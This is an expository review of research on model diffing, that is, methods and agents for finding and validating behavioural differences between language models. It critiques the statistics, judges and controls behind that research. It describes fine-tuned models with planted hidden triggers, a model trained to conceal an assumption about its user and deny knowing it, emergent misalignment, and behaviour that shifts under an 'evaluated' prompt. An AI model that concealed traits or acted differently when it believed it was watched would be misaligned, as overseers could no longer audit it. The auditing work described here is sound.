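Recovery varied widely between personas. The wish to influence the world appeared in the descriptions from 88% of contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to play that role. Statements about LGBTQ rights were still among the best prompts for revealing other personas, recovering 87% of them. A topic can therefore be useful for comparing two models even if one of them will not adopt a position on it.

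Descriptions that named the persona separated the models with a mean AUC of 0.96 in their own context and 0.92 in others. Descriptions that did not name it also separated the models well, with mean AUCs of 0.90 and 0.82. According to the researchers, these usually captured related but less specific traits. A description can therefore be accurate and highly predictive without identifying what someone changed.

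The design of the test makes such descriptions likely. The added instruction told the model to speak directly, as if the opinions were its own, while the original model received no instruction. In one example, the original model replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions, and the model with a Hindu persona discussed the Vedas. A description saying only that the modified model expresses its own opinions would probably pass for almost any persona. Giving the original model the same instruction with a neutral background would have separated the effect of the persona from that of role-playing.

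### A distilled, an edited and an "unlearned" model

Pope and colleagues next applied the pipeline to three real modifications. *Reasoning distillation* trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. *Knowledge editing* changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by directly altering its weights. *Unlearning* retrained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter.

Besides TruthfulQA, the researchers used two large prompt sets. Persona contains statements in 135 categories of opinion and personality, and BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, many about particular people. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

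| Modification | Persona (135 descriptions) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

(The text of the paper swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for distillation and editing, but 25 of 15 descriptions cannot have passed.)

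The researchers conclude that distillation changed the model most and unlearning least. That order holds on the persona prompts, but on BOLD, editing produced more validated descriptions than distillation. This may be partly because each description received 200 ratings for editing and 120 for distillation.

The distilled model stayed on the subject, reasoned step by step and described itself as an AI without personal goals. The original drifted into anecdotes and sometimes endorsed harmful statements. The researchers suggest that the distilled model picked up its more cautious values from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from human feedback. But the original's wandering answers suggest that it was the version of Llama without chat training. If so, a simpler explanation is that almost any training on well-behaved answers might have had a similar effect. Retraining the same model on ordinary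 chat answers would test this.

Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers processed the texts. They let the distilled model reason for up to 196 tokens before answering, then removed the reasoning. But one validated description mentions the tag that marks the end of the reasoning, so some of it remained in the answers and would make their source easy to recognise.

Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One edit taught the model that Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Another placed the death of a man called Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. After the ten edits, the model often turned to politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. It described film actors as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. In one run, the summary of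 themes cited this drift in descriptions from 11 of the 15 TruthfulQA contexts and 15 of the 50 BOLD contexts, but only 4 of the 135 persona contexts.

The researchers attribute the drift to the edited facts. Tirana and Tajikistan make this plausible, but none of the ten edits mentions Belarus. The edited model might associate Belarus with the other places, or the edits might have damaged the model in a less specific way. Repeating the experiment with ten facts about South America, for example, would help distinguish these explanations.

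A conventional test had missed most of this. It measured the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No" to each persona statement, which changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. One-word answers had the same weakness with distillation, where agreement with narcissistic statements rose by less than 4 points, but a description of how the two models discussed those statements had an AUC of 0.90.

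On the persona prompts, none of the 135 descriptions for unlearning passed, and their mean AUC was 0.50. On BOLD, the unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words or gave vague and incorrect completions. None of the descriptions from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter. Training the model to forget one set of names seems to have made it slightly worse at completing facts involving other names, an effect that questions about values would not reveal.

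The persona result also doesn't rule out small differences. With 400 ratings, a single real difference would need an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of passing. A difference with an AUC of 0.57, close to the weakest that passed on BOLD, would pass only about 17% of the time. The mean AUC of 0.59 on BOLD is probably a little high, because it includes only descriptions that passed. The same descriptions averaged 0.55 on other contexts.

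An analyst who suspects that side effects will spread to related subjects can choose prompts about those subjects. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues) presents a tool that generates questions for measuring this spread, for example to test whether removing knowledge of virology also affects answers about allergies. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the side effects of unlearning and retraining by comparing features inside the two models.

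### What a validated description means

A description passes if it helps the judge tell which model wrote an answer, even if part of the description is false. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description, and these combined descriptions do well because the test rewards telling the models apart.

One validated description of the distilled model, with an AUC of 0.92, mentioned step-by-step reasoning, transparency, contradictory claims, anecdotes and a willingness to harm or deceive. Suppose step-by-step reasoning occurs in 80% of the distilled model's answers and 5% of the original's. A judge that looked only for such reasoning would achieve an AUC of about 0.88. The description could then easily pass validation even if the two models endorsed harm equally often.

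An analyst who cares about one clause should therefore test it alone. Pope and colleagues did something close to this by writing much shorter versions of some descriptions and scoring those. For the narcissism prompts, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, so the omitted details had contributed much of the separation. For the prompts about LGBTQ rights, it barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75.

This matters most for claims that would worry a developer. According to the summary for knowledge editing, the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. One validated description, with an AUC of only 0.58, similarly claims that the edited model was more willing to treat deception as a means to a good end. But that description also mentions religious and psychological language, which alone might have been enough for it to pass. The summary's claim was not tested directly, because the pipeline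 validates only the individual descriptions, even though a reader is likely to see the summary first.

The one-sided test checks the direction of a description. If the proposing model swaps the two sources, the judge's ratings will separate them in the opposite direction and the AUC will fall below 0.5. The test will then reject the description, even though the models do differ.

Each context produces its own description, and many describe the same change, so the number of validated descriptions is not a count of separate differences either. To reduce repetition, the pipeline periodically tells the proposing model which themes it has already covered. In a comparison using another judge, turning this instruction off raised the number of validated descriptions of the distilled model from 117 to 124, but their wording overlapped more.

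A validated description also doesn't explain why the models differ. Anthropic separates description from explanation in CHIVE, a system that investigates unexpected behaviour in transcripts. Each investigation produces a written explanation and experiments that edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. The researchers do not treat the written explanation as established. For a modified model, the corresponding experiment would change the modification, for example by leaving out the edit about Tirana.

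### Other judges, repeated runs and a missing control

Pope and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other judges. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions per prompt set.

| Judge | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

All three judges found the most differences for distillation and the fewest for unlearning. But switching judges could halve the count for editing and reduce the unlearning total over the three prompt sets from ten to one or two. Someone who had used only Gemini would have concluded that unlearning had almost no side effects.

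The differences that only Qwen detected may be real. Because the judge isn't shown which model wrote an answer, its mistakes usually add noise and make real differences harder to detect. They would not normally make it rate one model's answers higher when the models are the same. Qwen was probably the most sensitive judge, so its zero on the persona prompts is more informative than a zero from either of the others.

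The researchers conclude that the method is highly reproducible because differences between the three runs explained only 0.02% of the variance in AUC, compared with 37% for the type of modification. This shows that the average AUC is stable, which is unsurprising when each run's average covers 600 descriptions, but not that the same descriptions would recur. Each run produced new descriptions, and the number validated for knowledge editing on the persona prompts had a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 12.

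None of the experiments compares a model with itself. The closest is the unlearning comparison on the persona prompts, where no description passed in any of the three runs. This is reassuring, but the two models were still different, and the result doesn't show whether false findings occur on the other prompt sets. On TruthfulQA, the reported mean and spread for unlearning imply that two descriptions passed in one run and none in the other two. Those two descriptions might reflect a small real difference, or they might be false findings caused by counting repeated answers to the same question as independent.

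Comparing two sets of answers from the same model would help to settle this. If the tests are independent and their p-values are correct, at most 5% of such comparisons should produce any false findings after the correction. At nine cents per description, one comparison would cost about $12 on all 135 persona contexts and less than $2 on the 15 TruthfulQA contexts.

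## Two Gemini releases and two fine-tuned models: which differences are found and which are missed

Testing descriptions on new prompts can remove false ones, but it can't reveal missed differences. A method can propose only differences that show up in the texts it examines, and it may overlook some of those. Researchers call the automatic search for such differences *model diffing*. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two search methods on three pairs of models. In two of the pairs, one model was a *fine-tuned* version of the other, meaning that it had received further training on a small, specialised dataset. The researchers therefore knew one difference that the methods should find. The third pair consisted of two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable version and a preview from September 2025.

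In each pair, both models answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The methods used these answers to propose descriptions, which the researchers then checked on answers to 500 other prompts.

### Two ways to propose a description

The first method has a language model read the answers in pairs. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o read a few pairs at a time and name scales on which two models differ, such as formal to friendly. Other models then judged which answer in each pair was higher on each scale. In one comparison, Llama-3-70B's answers had more jokes and formatting than those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and fewer comments on ethics. The scales were enough to tell which model wrote which answer 80% of the time, although running the system again could produce different scales.

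Kempf and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each listed difference to an embedding and groups similar ones.
3. Gemini summarises each group in one description.
4. The description goes to whichever model most of the group's differences named. If the majority is below 65%, the software discards the group.

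The placeholder in step 2 prevents contradictory findings. Suppose Gemini writes 50 notes that model A is wordier and 50 that model B is. If the notes kept the models' names, they might form two unanimous groups, and the method would report that each model is wordier than the other. With the placeholder, they form one evenly split group, which step 4 removes. The 65% rule is weak protection against chance results in small groups, since ten notes with random directions will split at least seven to three about a third of the time.

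The second method is the sparse autoencoder approach of Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, which counts how many answers from each model activate each feature. Here Llama 3.3 70B processes the answers, and the autoencoder has about 65,000 features, such as "mentions of dogs". Gemini then describes the largest differences. Kempf and colleagues also gave Llama the prompt, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

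### Frequency and accuracy

To check a description, a judge reads a held-out prompt with both answers and decides which answer fits the description better, or that neither does. The researchers don't tell the judge which model the description is about. A verdict counts as 1 if it picks the expected model, −1 if it picks the other model and 0 if it picks neither. Over *n* pairs of answers, the *frequency* and *accuracy* of a description are

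f = (number of 1s and −1s) / n

acc = (number of 1s) / (number of 1s and −1s).

Frequency (f) measures how often the description separates the two answers, and accuracy (acc) measures how often it then points to the right model. Earlier work combined the two into one net score, the average verdict, which equals f(2acc − 1). Dunlap and colleagues' score has this form. If a text either has the property or lacks it, and the judge answers "neither" whenever both answers have it or both lack it, the net score estimates D(h), the gap in rates defined at the start.

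The net score can be the same for very different descriptions. Suppose one description applies to 50 of 500 pairs and is right every time, so f = 0.10 and acc = 1. Another applies to all 500 pairs and is right in 275, so f = 1 and acc = 0.55. The net scores are

0.10 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.10 and 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.10.

The first description would let a user confidently predict which model will behave in a certain way on certain prompts, while the second is barely better than a coin toss on any prompt. The evidence for the first is also much stronger. Random guessing would match the first result less than once in a quadrillion attempts, but it would do at least as well as the second about 1.4% of the time. Among 40 worthless descriptions that apply to every pair, the chance that at least one would do that well is more than 40%.

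Frequency alone is not evidence of a difference. Two answers almost never have the same length, so "gives shorter answers" would apply to nearly every pair even if both answers came from the same model, but its accuracy would be about 50%. The judge's instructions also raise frequency, because they allow "neither" only if the two answers are still tied after several tie-breaking rules.

### What the two methods found

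The table shows some of the descriptions, with net scores calculated from the other two columns. The fine-tuned Qwen is a small open model trained on risky financial advice, which causes the emergent misalignment described earlier.

| Description | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
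| Fine-tuned Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen invents facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often as an overconfident simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Gemini preview uses tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| Gemini preview uses pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
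| Gemini preview structures answers with headings and sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.35 |
| Gemini preview uses more mathematical notation | Autoencoder | 78.7% | 18.8% | 0.11 |

A developer would most want to see the first row, but it has the lowest net score. The judge found harmful advice in 17 of the 500 pairs and attributed it to the fine-tuned model every time. If the judge had chosen between the models at random in those 17 pairs, this would happen about once in 130,000 attempts. Dunlap and colleagues' system would still have discarded this description, because it drops any scale with a net score below 0.05.

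The autoencoder method's description of harmful advice also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive or too simple, so its five times higher frequency doesn't mean that the method found five times as much harm. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original model's, and a judge could easily call such a short answer simplistic even if its advice is sound.

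Only the language-model method reported the change in length. The autoencoder method has no feature that counts words, and differences in length could make its counts misleading. It counts a feature as present if the feature is active anywhere in an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain it. A feature active on a random 0.5% of tokens in both models' answers would appear in about 92% of answers with 496 tokens and 29% of answers with 68. This would look like a large difference between the models, when the only difference is length.

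The researchers checked some findings about the two Gemini releases by searching the answers for the relevant symbols. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The 13-point rise in tables is close to the net score of 0.11, so the judge's verdicts seem reliable for a property this easy to see. According to Kempf and colleagues, nobody had documented these changes before.

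Most of the other descriptions of the Gemini releases were less reliable. Their average accuracy was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder method, compared with over 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models. This may be because two releases of a commercial model differ less than a small model does before and after training on an unusual dataset.

### Tables or pipe characters

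Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. They differed most in level of abstraction, which three language models rated from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (broad tendencies). "Uses tables" scored 3.0, while the description in terms of pipe and hyphen characters scored 1.33. Average ratings were 3.8 to 4.3 for the language-model method and 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder method.

Anyone can check a claim about pipe characters with a text search, and an engineer whose software has to display the answers needs to know which symbols they contain. But a search for pipes would miss a table written in HTML and would also find pipes in computer code. "Uses tables" gives a reader a better idea of what to expect, although checking it requires a judge.

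A low-level detail can also be irrelevant. One of the autoencoder method's descriptions was that the fine-tuned Qwen uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Its accuracy was 91%, but the harmful actions alone could account for that, a weakness of combined descriptions discussed in the previous section. When the same three language models rated how interesting each description would be if true, this one scored 4.33 out of 5, while the plain statement that the model provides harmful advice scored 2.67. The rating instructions favored specific and surprising claims, so a meaningless detail may have raised the score.

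Jiang and colleagues had reported that an autoencoder's descriptions differed more in frequency between the two groups of texts than those of two language-model methods. The language-model methods also cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues used an improved language-model method and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder in accuracy or frequency differences. The autoencoder may still be cheaper for comparing many models, because it has to process each model's answers only once.

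Kempf and colleagues also tried a third approach, which requires token probabilities. It finds the points in an answer where two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then has each model continue from each point 20 times. At one such point in a reply to a request for an anniversary message, the Gemini preview started a heading every time, while the stable version started bold text every time. Most of the differences it found were in formatting, probably because a difference in reasoning or attitude rarely depends on one token.

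### Agents that write their own prompts

The results of all these methods depend on which prompts the researchers choose. After one round of Dunlap and colleagues' procedure, the scales identified which model wrote which answer for 74% of writing and chat prompts, but only 65% of prompts about science, technology and mathematics. Rare differences are a bigger problem. If one prompt in 1,000 reveals a difference, a random set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. Even if the set contains one, a single pair of answers can't form a group.

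Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) tests language-model agents that compare two models by writing their own prompts. An agent starts from an ordinary request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and has ten turns to explore. It can request up to five answers at a time from each model, form a hypothesis and test it on other prompts. It then reports one difference and when it occurs, or reports that it found none. For each pair of models, the agent ran from 50 different starting prompts.

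Some of the reported differences would be hard to find in a general collection of prompts. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both names and genders. When refusing to explain how to make weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide helpline, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the request mentioned self-harm. The team checked some of the findings and confirmed them.

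As a control, the team gave the agents two copies of the same model, so any difference the agents reported would be false. Such reports were generally rare. When the agents compared two different Gemini models, they reported a difference in nearly all of the 50 runs, so sampling noise cannot explain most of those reports.

However, this control doesn't show that the reports are accurate, because only chance can mislead an agent when the models are identical. An agent comparing different models can also describe a real difference wrongly, for example by claiming that it holds for all programming questions when it holds for only a few.

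### Planted triggers and behaviours

To test for this second kind of error, the team planted differences that each had a *behaviour* and a *trigger*, the condition under which the behaviour occurs. The behaviours were replying in French, never using the letter "e" and writing in British English. The seven triggers included prompts under 30 words, prompts that mention an animal and prompts with spelling errors.

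A language model scored each report, giving 0.5 for the correct behaviour and 0.5 for the correct trigger, or 0.25 for a narrower version of either. In one case, one model's planted behaviour was to reply in French to prompts under 30 words. The agent reported French replies to English prompts of up to about 175 characters, roughly the length of 30 English words, and received the full score of 1.

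The agents were generally better at identifying behaviours than triggers. The team warns that this may be due to the particular behaviours and triggers it chose, but there is also a general reason to expect it. One reply in French is enough to reveal the behaviour, but it leaves many possible triggers. If the prompt was "Count from 1 to 10", the trigger could be that the prompt is in English, is short, is a command or contains a number, all of which were on the team's list. To identify the right one, the agent has to find similar prompts that do not produce French. For the trigger "written in English", that means trying another language, which the agent may never do.

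A missed trigger can make a report false. In another test, the planted model switched between two and four spaces of indentation in Python code, but only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model uses four spaces and the other two, without any condition. The report scored 0.5 for this behaviour, although predictions based on it would be wrong for almost every prompt, since few programming requests mention animals.

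A separate language model checked each prompt for the trigger, and the team included the planted instruction in the system prompt only when the trigger was present. A permanent instruction such as "reply in French if the prompt mentions an animal" could also change answers to prompts without animals. An agent that reported such a change would be correct but would get no credit.

Jiang and colleagues' results show that this concern is realistic. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash about 2,000 programming problems, with and without the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]". With the prompt, the share of answers with structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points and the share with formal, academic definitions rose by 18 points, although the prompt asked for neither. In the endpoint audits described above, even a system prompt of a single space sometimes changed the distribution of texts.

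Even if the instruction is inserted only when the trigger is present, it may change more than the intended behaviour. The team also told the planted model never to reveal its system prompt. In one run, the agent reported that when asked whether it was Gemini, the planted model called itself a large language model trained by Google, while the ordinary model confirmed the name. The reported difference scored zero, but it may have been a real effect of the secrecy instruction.

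For subtler behaviours, the team used rewriting instead of instructions. The model answered normally, then rewrote its answer with one small change, such as different indentation or 10% more words. The team used these changes to test whether agents do better when they see two models instead of one, and they almost always did. In the indentation test, an agent that saw only the modified model reported that the model's stories kept reusing the names Barnaby and Elias. That may well be true, but the unmodified model probably reuses them too.

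An agent with no second model has to rely on its own idea of what is normal, which helps little when answers are 10% longer than usual. Even an agent with both models would need about 140 answers from each to detect this change with 80% power, if the length of answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 30% of the mean. Ten requests for five answers each would give only 50.

### More places to look, more chances to be wrong

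An agent that chooses its own prompts can also keep searching until it finds a pattern produced by chance. Suppose a trait occurs in half the answers of two identical models. If an agent collects five answers from each, the trait will appear in all five from one model and none from the other about once in 512 comparisons, by chance alone. An agent that looks for 100 such traits in each of 50 runs will find about ten of these contrasts. Like the people who read ten harvest stories, it could count correctly and still be misled. Google DeepMind instructs the agent to distrust small samples and to try to disprove its hypothesis on other prompts, but the agent decides when it has enough evidence.

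*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of judgment is wrong. It tested five methods in which one language model searches for patterns in a second model's behavior, such as dishes for which the second model writes longer recipes in French than in English. None of the methods used statistical tests. The researchers tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

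The researchers then reserved half of each method's queries to test its findings. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns because they had fewer queries left for searching and the test rejected some real patterns. These methods examined one model at a time and did not include Google DeepMind's agent, which may do better because it compares two models and is told to be sceptical. The results still suggest that an agent's confidence in a finding is a poor substitute for testing it on new answers.

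An agent that checks an ordinary p-value after every batch of answers and stops as soon as the result is significant will produce too many false findings. Madras and colleagues use *e-values* instead. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if there is no real pattern, like the money left from a one-dollar stake after a fair bet. The agent can multiply the e-values of successive batches, so it may decide after each batch whether to continue.

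The e-value that a finding needs depends on how many patterns the agent has tested. With 50 patterns and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 50 / 0.10 = 500. If ten patterns pass together, each needs only 50. Standard versions of the procedure require the researcher to set a maximum number of patterns in advance, which makes the threshold too strict if the agent tests fewer. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, and it found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target. In return, it restricts the search. In one version, the component that chooses what to test next receives only rough scores, not the answers.

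Even a finding that passes such a test applies only to the kind of prompt the agent wrote. If one model adds a helpline number to all five of its answers, that doesn't show how often users will see one, because the agent designed the prompts to bring out the difference. A fixed set of real prompts can provide that estimate. The two approaches work well together if agents propose descriptions and a judge measures their frequency and accuracy on ordinary prompts.

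### A model that assumes its user is a woman

Both teams also tried to find a hidden trait in a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and both failed. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had trained this model to assume that the user is female without admitting it. The training data included 500 first-person questions on topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers suited to a woman, and examples in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers added ten times as many unrelated chat examples so that the small dataset would not distort the model's internal activity. They then asked two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original model did no better than chance, while the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when told the gender.

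Neither method that Kempf and colleagues tested found this assumption. Both found that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive. The language-model method also found that the fine-tuned model invented facts more often, with an accuracy of 72%. These differences were real but were side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the assumption hardly ever appearing in the answers they collected. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal it. The researchers generated 200 more answers to each of these prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. But the fine-tuned model did assume a female user on questions like those in its training, such as what to wear to a wedding.

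The shortage of suitable prompts is only part of this explanation. If the trait had appeared in every response to those 57 prompts, its frequency would have been about 5.7%, higher than the 3.4% for Qwen's harmful advice, which both methods found. The trait must also have been weak on prompts that seemed suitable. One of them asked for a chapter of a travel guide to Morocco. The reader of a guidebook is not the user, so a model trained on first-person questions may have been less likely to apply its assumption.

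The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. Errors like these could hide a small difference, but probably not a large one.

Google DeepMind's agents were free to ask about weddings, so a fixed set of prompts can't explain why they missed the trait. The agents reported that the fine-tuned model wrote single plain paragraphs, answered logic puzzles without explanation and no longer identified itself as an AI when discussing safety. The team argues that the problem was the fine-tuned model, because its training produced many changes more noticeable than the intended one.

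The design of the agent makes this explanation plausible. Each run ends with one reported difference, and the change in length and formatting is visible in the first few answers to almost any prompt. In all 50 runs, the agent could have confirmed that change within a few turns and stopped. The reports are correct and useful to a developer who wants to know what the training changed, but the search failed as a check for a hidden trait, because the right question would have revealed it.

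The two explanations can both be true. The trait was almost absent on ordinary prompts, and agents that could have written better prompts had already found something else to report. Telling the agents about the changes in length and formatting and asking them to look for other differences could test the second explanation.

Another would be to train a model with fewer side effects. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post noticed that the training examples were themselves short and plain, so the model may have copied their style. The unrelated chat examples may have contributed too, since there were ten times as many. The commenter suggested telling the original model in its system prompt that the user is female, collecting its answers to a wide range of questions, and training it on those answers without the system prompt. The new model should write much like the original except where the user's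 gender matters, so agents would have fewer other differences to report.

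## One complaint in 36 writing styles: separating persona from wording

There are many ways to tell a model in a system prompt that its user is a woman, and the choice of words may change the answers for reasons unrelated to gender. Every persona has this problem, because it reaches the model only as text. Someone who writes one prompt for a young customer and another for an old one, then compares the answers, is comparing two wordings as well as two ages. The wording can matter a great deal. In the experiment described earlier, even a double bar between the parts of a prompt changed a model's stated opinions.

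Collecting more answers to the same two prompts does not separate the effect of persona from the effect of wording. Suppose a model recommends a refund in about half its answers, and rewording a prompt shifts that rate with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. We write one prompt for each of two personas that have no effect, and collect 1,000 answers to each. If we allow only for sampling noise, the standard error of the gap between the two refund rates is about 2.2 points, so we call any gap above 4.4 points significant. But the difference in wording produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so we will report a persona effect about three times in four.

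### A thousand complaints, two rewriters

The paraphrase baseline introduced at the start addresses this problem. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used one in a study of complaints about US financial companies. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest instructed the models to preserve every fact and change only the style.

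Three systems then chose a remedy for each complaint: no action, a non-monetary correction or money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each chose one remedy for every complaint they had rewritten themselves. The third system, TypeSafe's Jev, gave a probability for each remedy for both sets of rewrites.

A persona is itself a way of writing, so Priest separates persona from wording by distinguishing what two independent rewrites for the same persona share from what is peculiar to one of them. If both rewriters make an older customer more polite and both versions get a better remedy, the effect comes from the persona as these models portray it. If only one version gets a better remedy, its particular phrasing may be the cause.

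Priest also had Jev score 1,000 texts twice and used all six possible orders of the three remedies. After exploring 2,000 complaints, Priest recorded the main hypotheses and the planned analysis, then tested the hypotheses once on 1,000 new complaints. Testing on new complaints serves the same purpose here as checking a description on new prompts.

### Rewording against a change of persona

The table shows the average total variation distance between two of Jev's sets of probabilities for the same complaint.

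| What differed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text scored twice) | 0.021 |
| The order of the remedies, reversed | 0.058 |
| The wording, with the same persona | 0.091 |
| The wording and the persona | 0.092 |

A distance of 0.092 means that about 9 percentage points of probability moved from some remedies to others. An analyst who had only the first and last rows would see a shift more than four times as large as the noise and might attribute it to the persona. The third row shows that nearly all of it also occurs when the persona stays the same.

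Subtracting 0.091 from 0.092 doesn't give the effect of a persona, because independent changes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If rewording moves the result by 1 unit and the persona moves it by 0.15 units in an unrelated direction, the combined distance is √(1² + 0.15²), or about 1.011. Priest found that pairs with different personas were 1.1% further apart than pairs with the same persona, so by this rough calculation, the persona's effect could be about 15% as large as that of rewording.

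The baseline of 0.091 reflects differences between models as well as rewording, because the two rewrites for each persona came from different models. Two rewrites by one model would probably be more alike.

### Splitting the variation into components

Priest therefore also used an *analysis of variance*, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Suppose Jev gives these probabilities of a monetary remedy for four versions of one complaint:

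| | First rewriter | Second rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Younger style | 10% | 20% |
| Older style | 14% | 24% |

The older style adds 4 points with both rewriters, which is a shared persona effect. The second rewriter's versions are 10 points higher in both styles, which is a rewriter effect. If the last figure were 16% instead of 24%, the older style would add 4 points with one rewriter and subtract 4 with the other. There would then be no shared persona effect, and the analysis would attribute this reversal to the combination of persona and rewriter.

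For the 1,000 held-out complaints, Priest divided the variation between different scores of the same complaint as follows.

| Source of variation in Jev's monetary probability | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects shared by both rewriters | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriter | 39% |
| Option order and repeated scoring | 12% |

The 39% is probably mostly due to wording, but we can't confirm this because each rewriter wrote only one version per persona. In the example, we could ask the second rewriter for ten more versions in the older style. If they averaged 24%, the original 16% would be due to the wording of that one version. If they stayed near 16%, the way this rewriter portrays older people would be lowering the probability for this complaint, which is arguably a persona effect. The 1.6% therefore leaves out any persona effect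 that only one rewriter produces.

The 47% comes from a shift that applies to all 36 versions of a complaint, though the shift may be up for one complaint and down for another. It doesn't distort the comparison of personas, because each rewriter wrote every persona. If one model had written all the young versions and the other all the old ones, we couldn't have told a rewriter effect from an age effect. Even without the 47%, the shared persona effects account for only about 3% of the remaining variation. The study used only two rewriters, and another pair of models could give quite different shares.

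### Small average gaps and unstable decisions

Personas do have an effect, even though their share of the variation is 1.6%. Nearly all of that share comes from styles that help some complaints and hurt others. A style's average effect across complaints accounts for only 0.04% of the variation but is still detectable. If the remedies count as 0, 1 and 2, Jev's expected score for GPT-4o-mini's rewrites was 0.014 higher for older styles than for younger ones, 0.006 higher for college-educated styles and 0.008 higher for high-status ones. All three differences were in the same direction with the other rewriter. Geography had no detectable effect.

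Such gaps are too small to detect in a single pair of texts. In a subset of 500 complaints, two versions of the same complaint differed by 0.084 on average, six times the age gap. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the older version would score higher in only about 55% of pairs. The gap becomes clear only when we average over many complaints, which cancels out random differences in wording.

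The gaps in monetary decisions were also small, within 0.5 percentage points for all three systems on the held-out complaints. This may slightly understate them, because GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low status was 0.84 points when Priest included the exploratory complaints. Few complaints receive money, so a gap of that size means complaints in a low-status style were about 8% less likely to receive it.

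Individual decisions were much less stable. Two styles of the same complaint received different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6 to 3.3% with Jev. The gaps are small despite this because a gap measures only the net difference. If the college-educated version alone receives money in 2.1% of pairs and the less educated version alone in 1.7%, the decisions differ in 3.8% of pairs, but the gap is 0.4 percentage points.

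GPT-4o-mini awarded money to only 8.6% of the texts. With a disagreement rate of 3.8%, this means that when one version of a complaint received money, a randomly chosen other version would be refused it about 22% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 28%.

Some of this instability is unrelated to style. When GPT-4o-mini decided the same texts again on a later day, 2.8% of its remedies changed. That figure includes changes between the two non-monetary outcomes, so we can't subtract it from the 3.8%. For Jev, the differences between texts seem to matter more. Averaging its probabilities over all six option orders, which should remove much of the other noise, reduced disagreement only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

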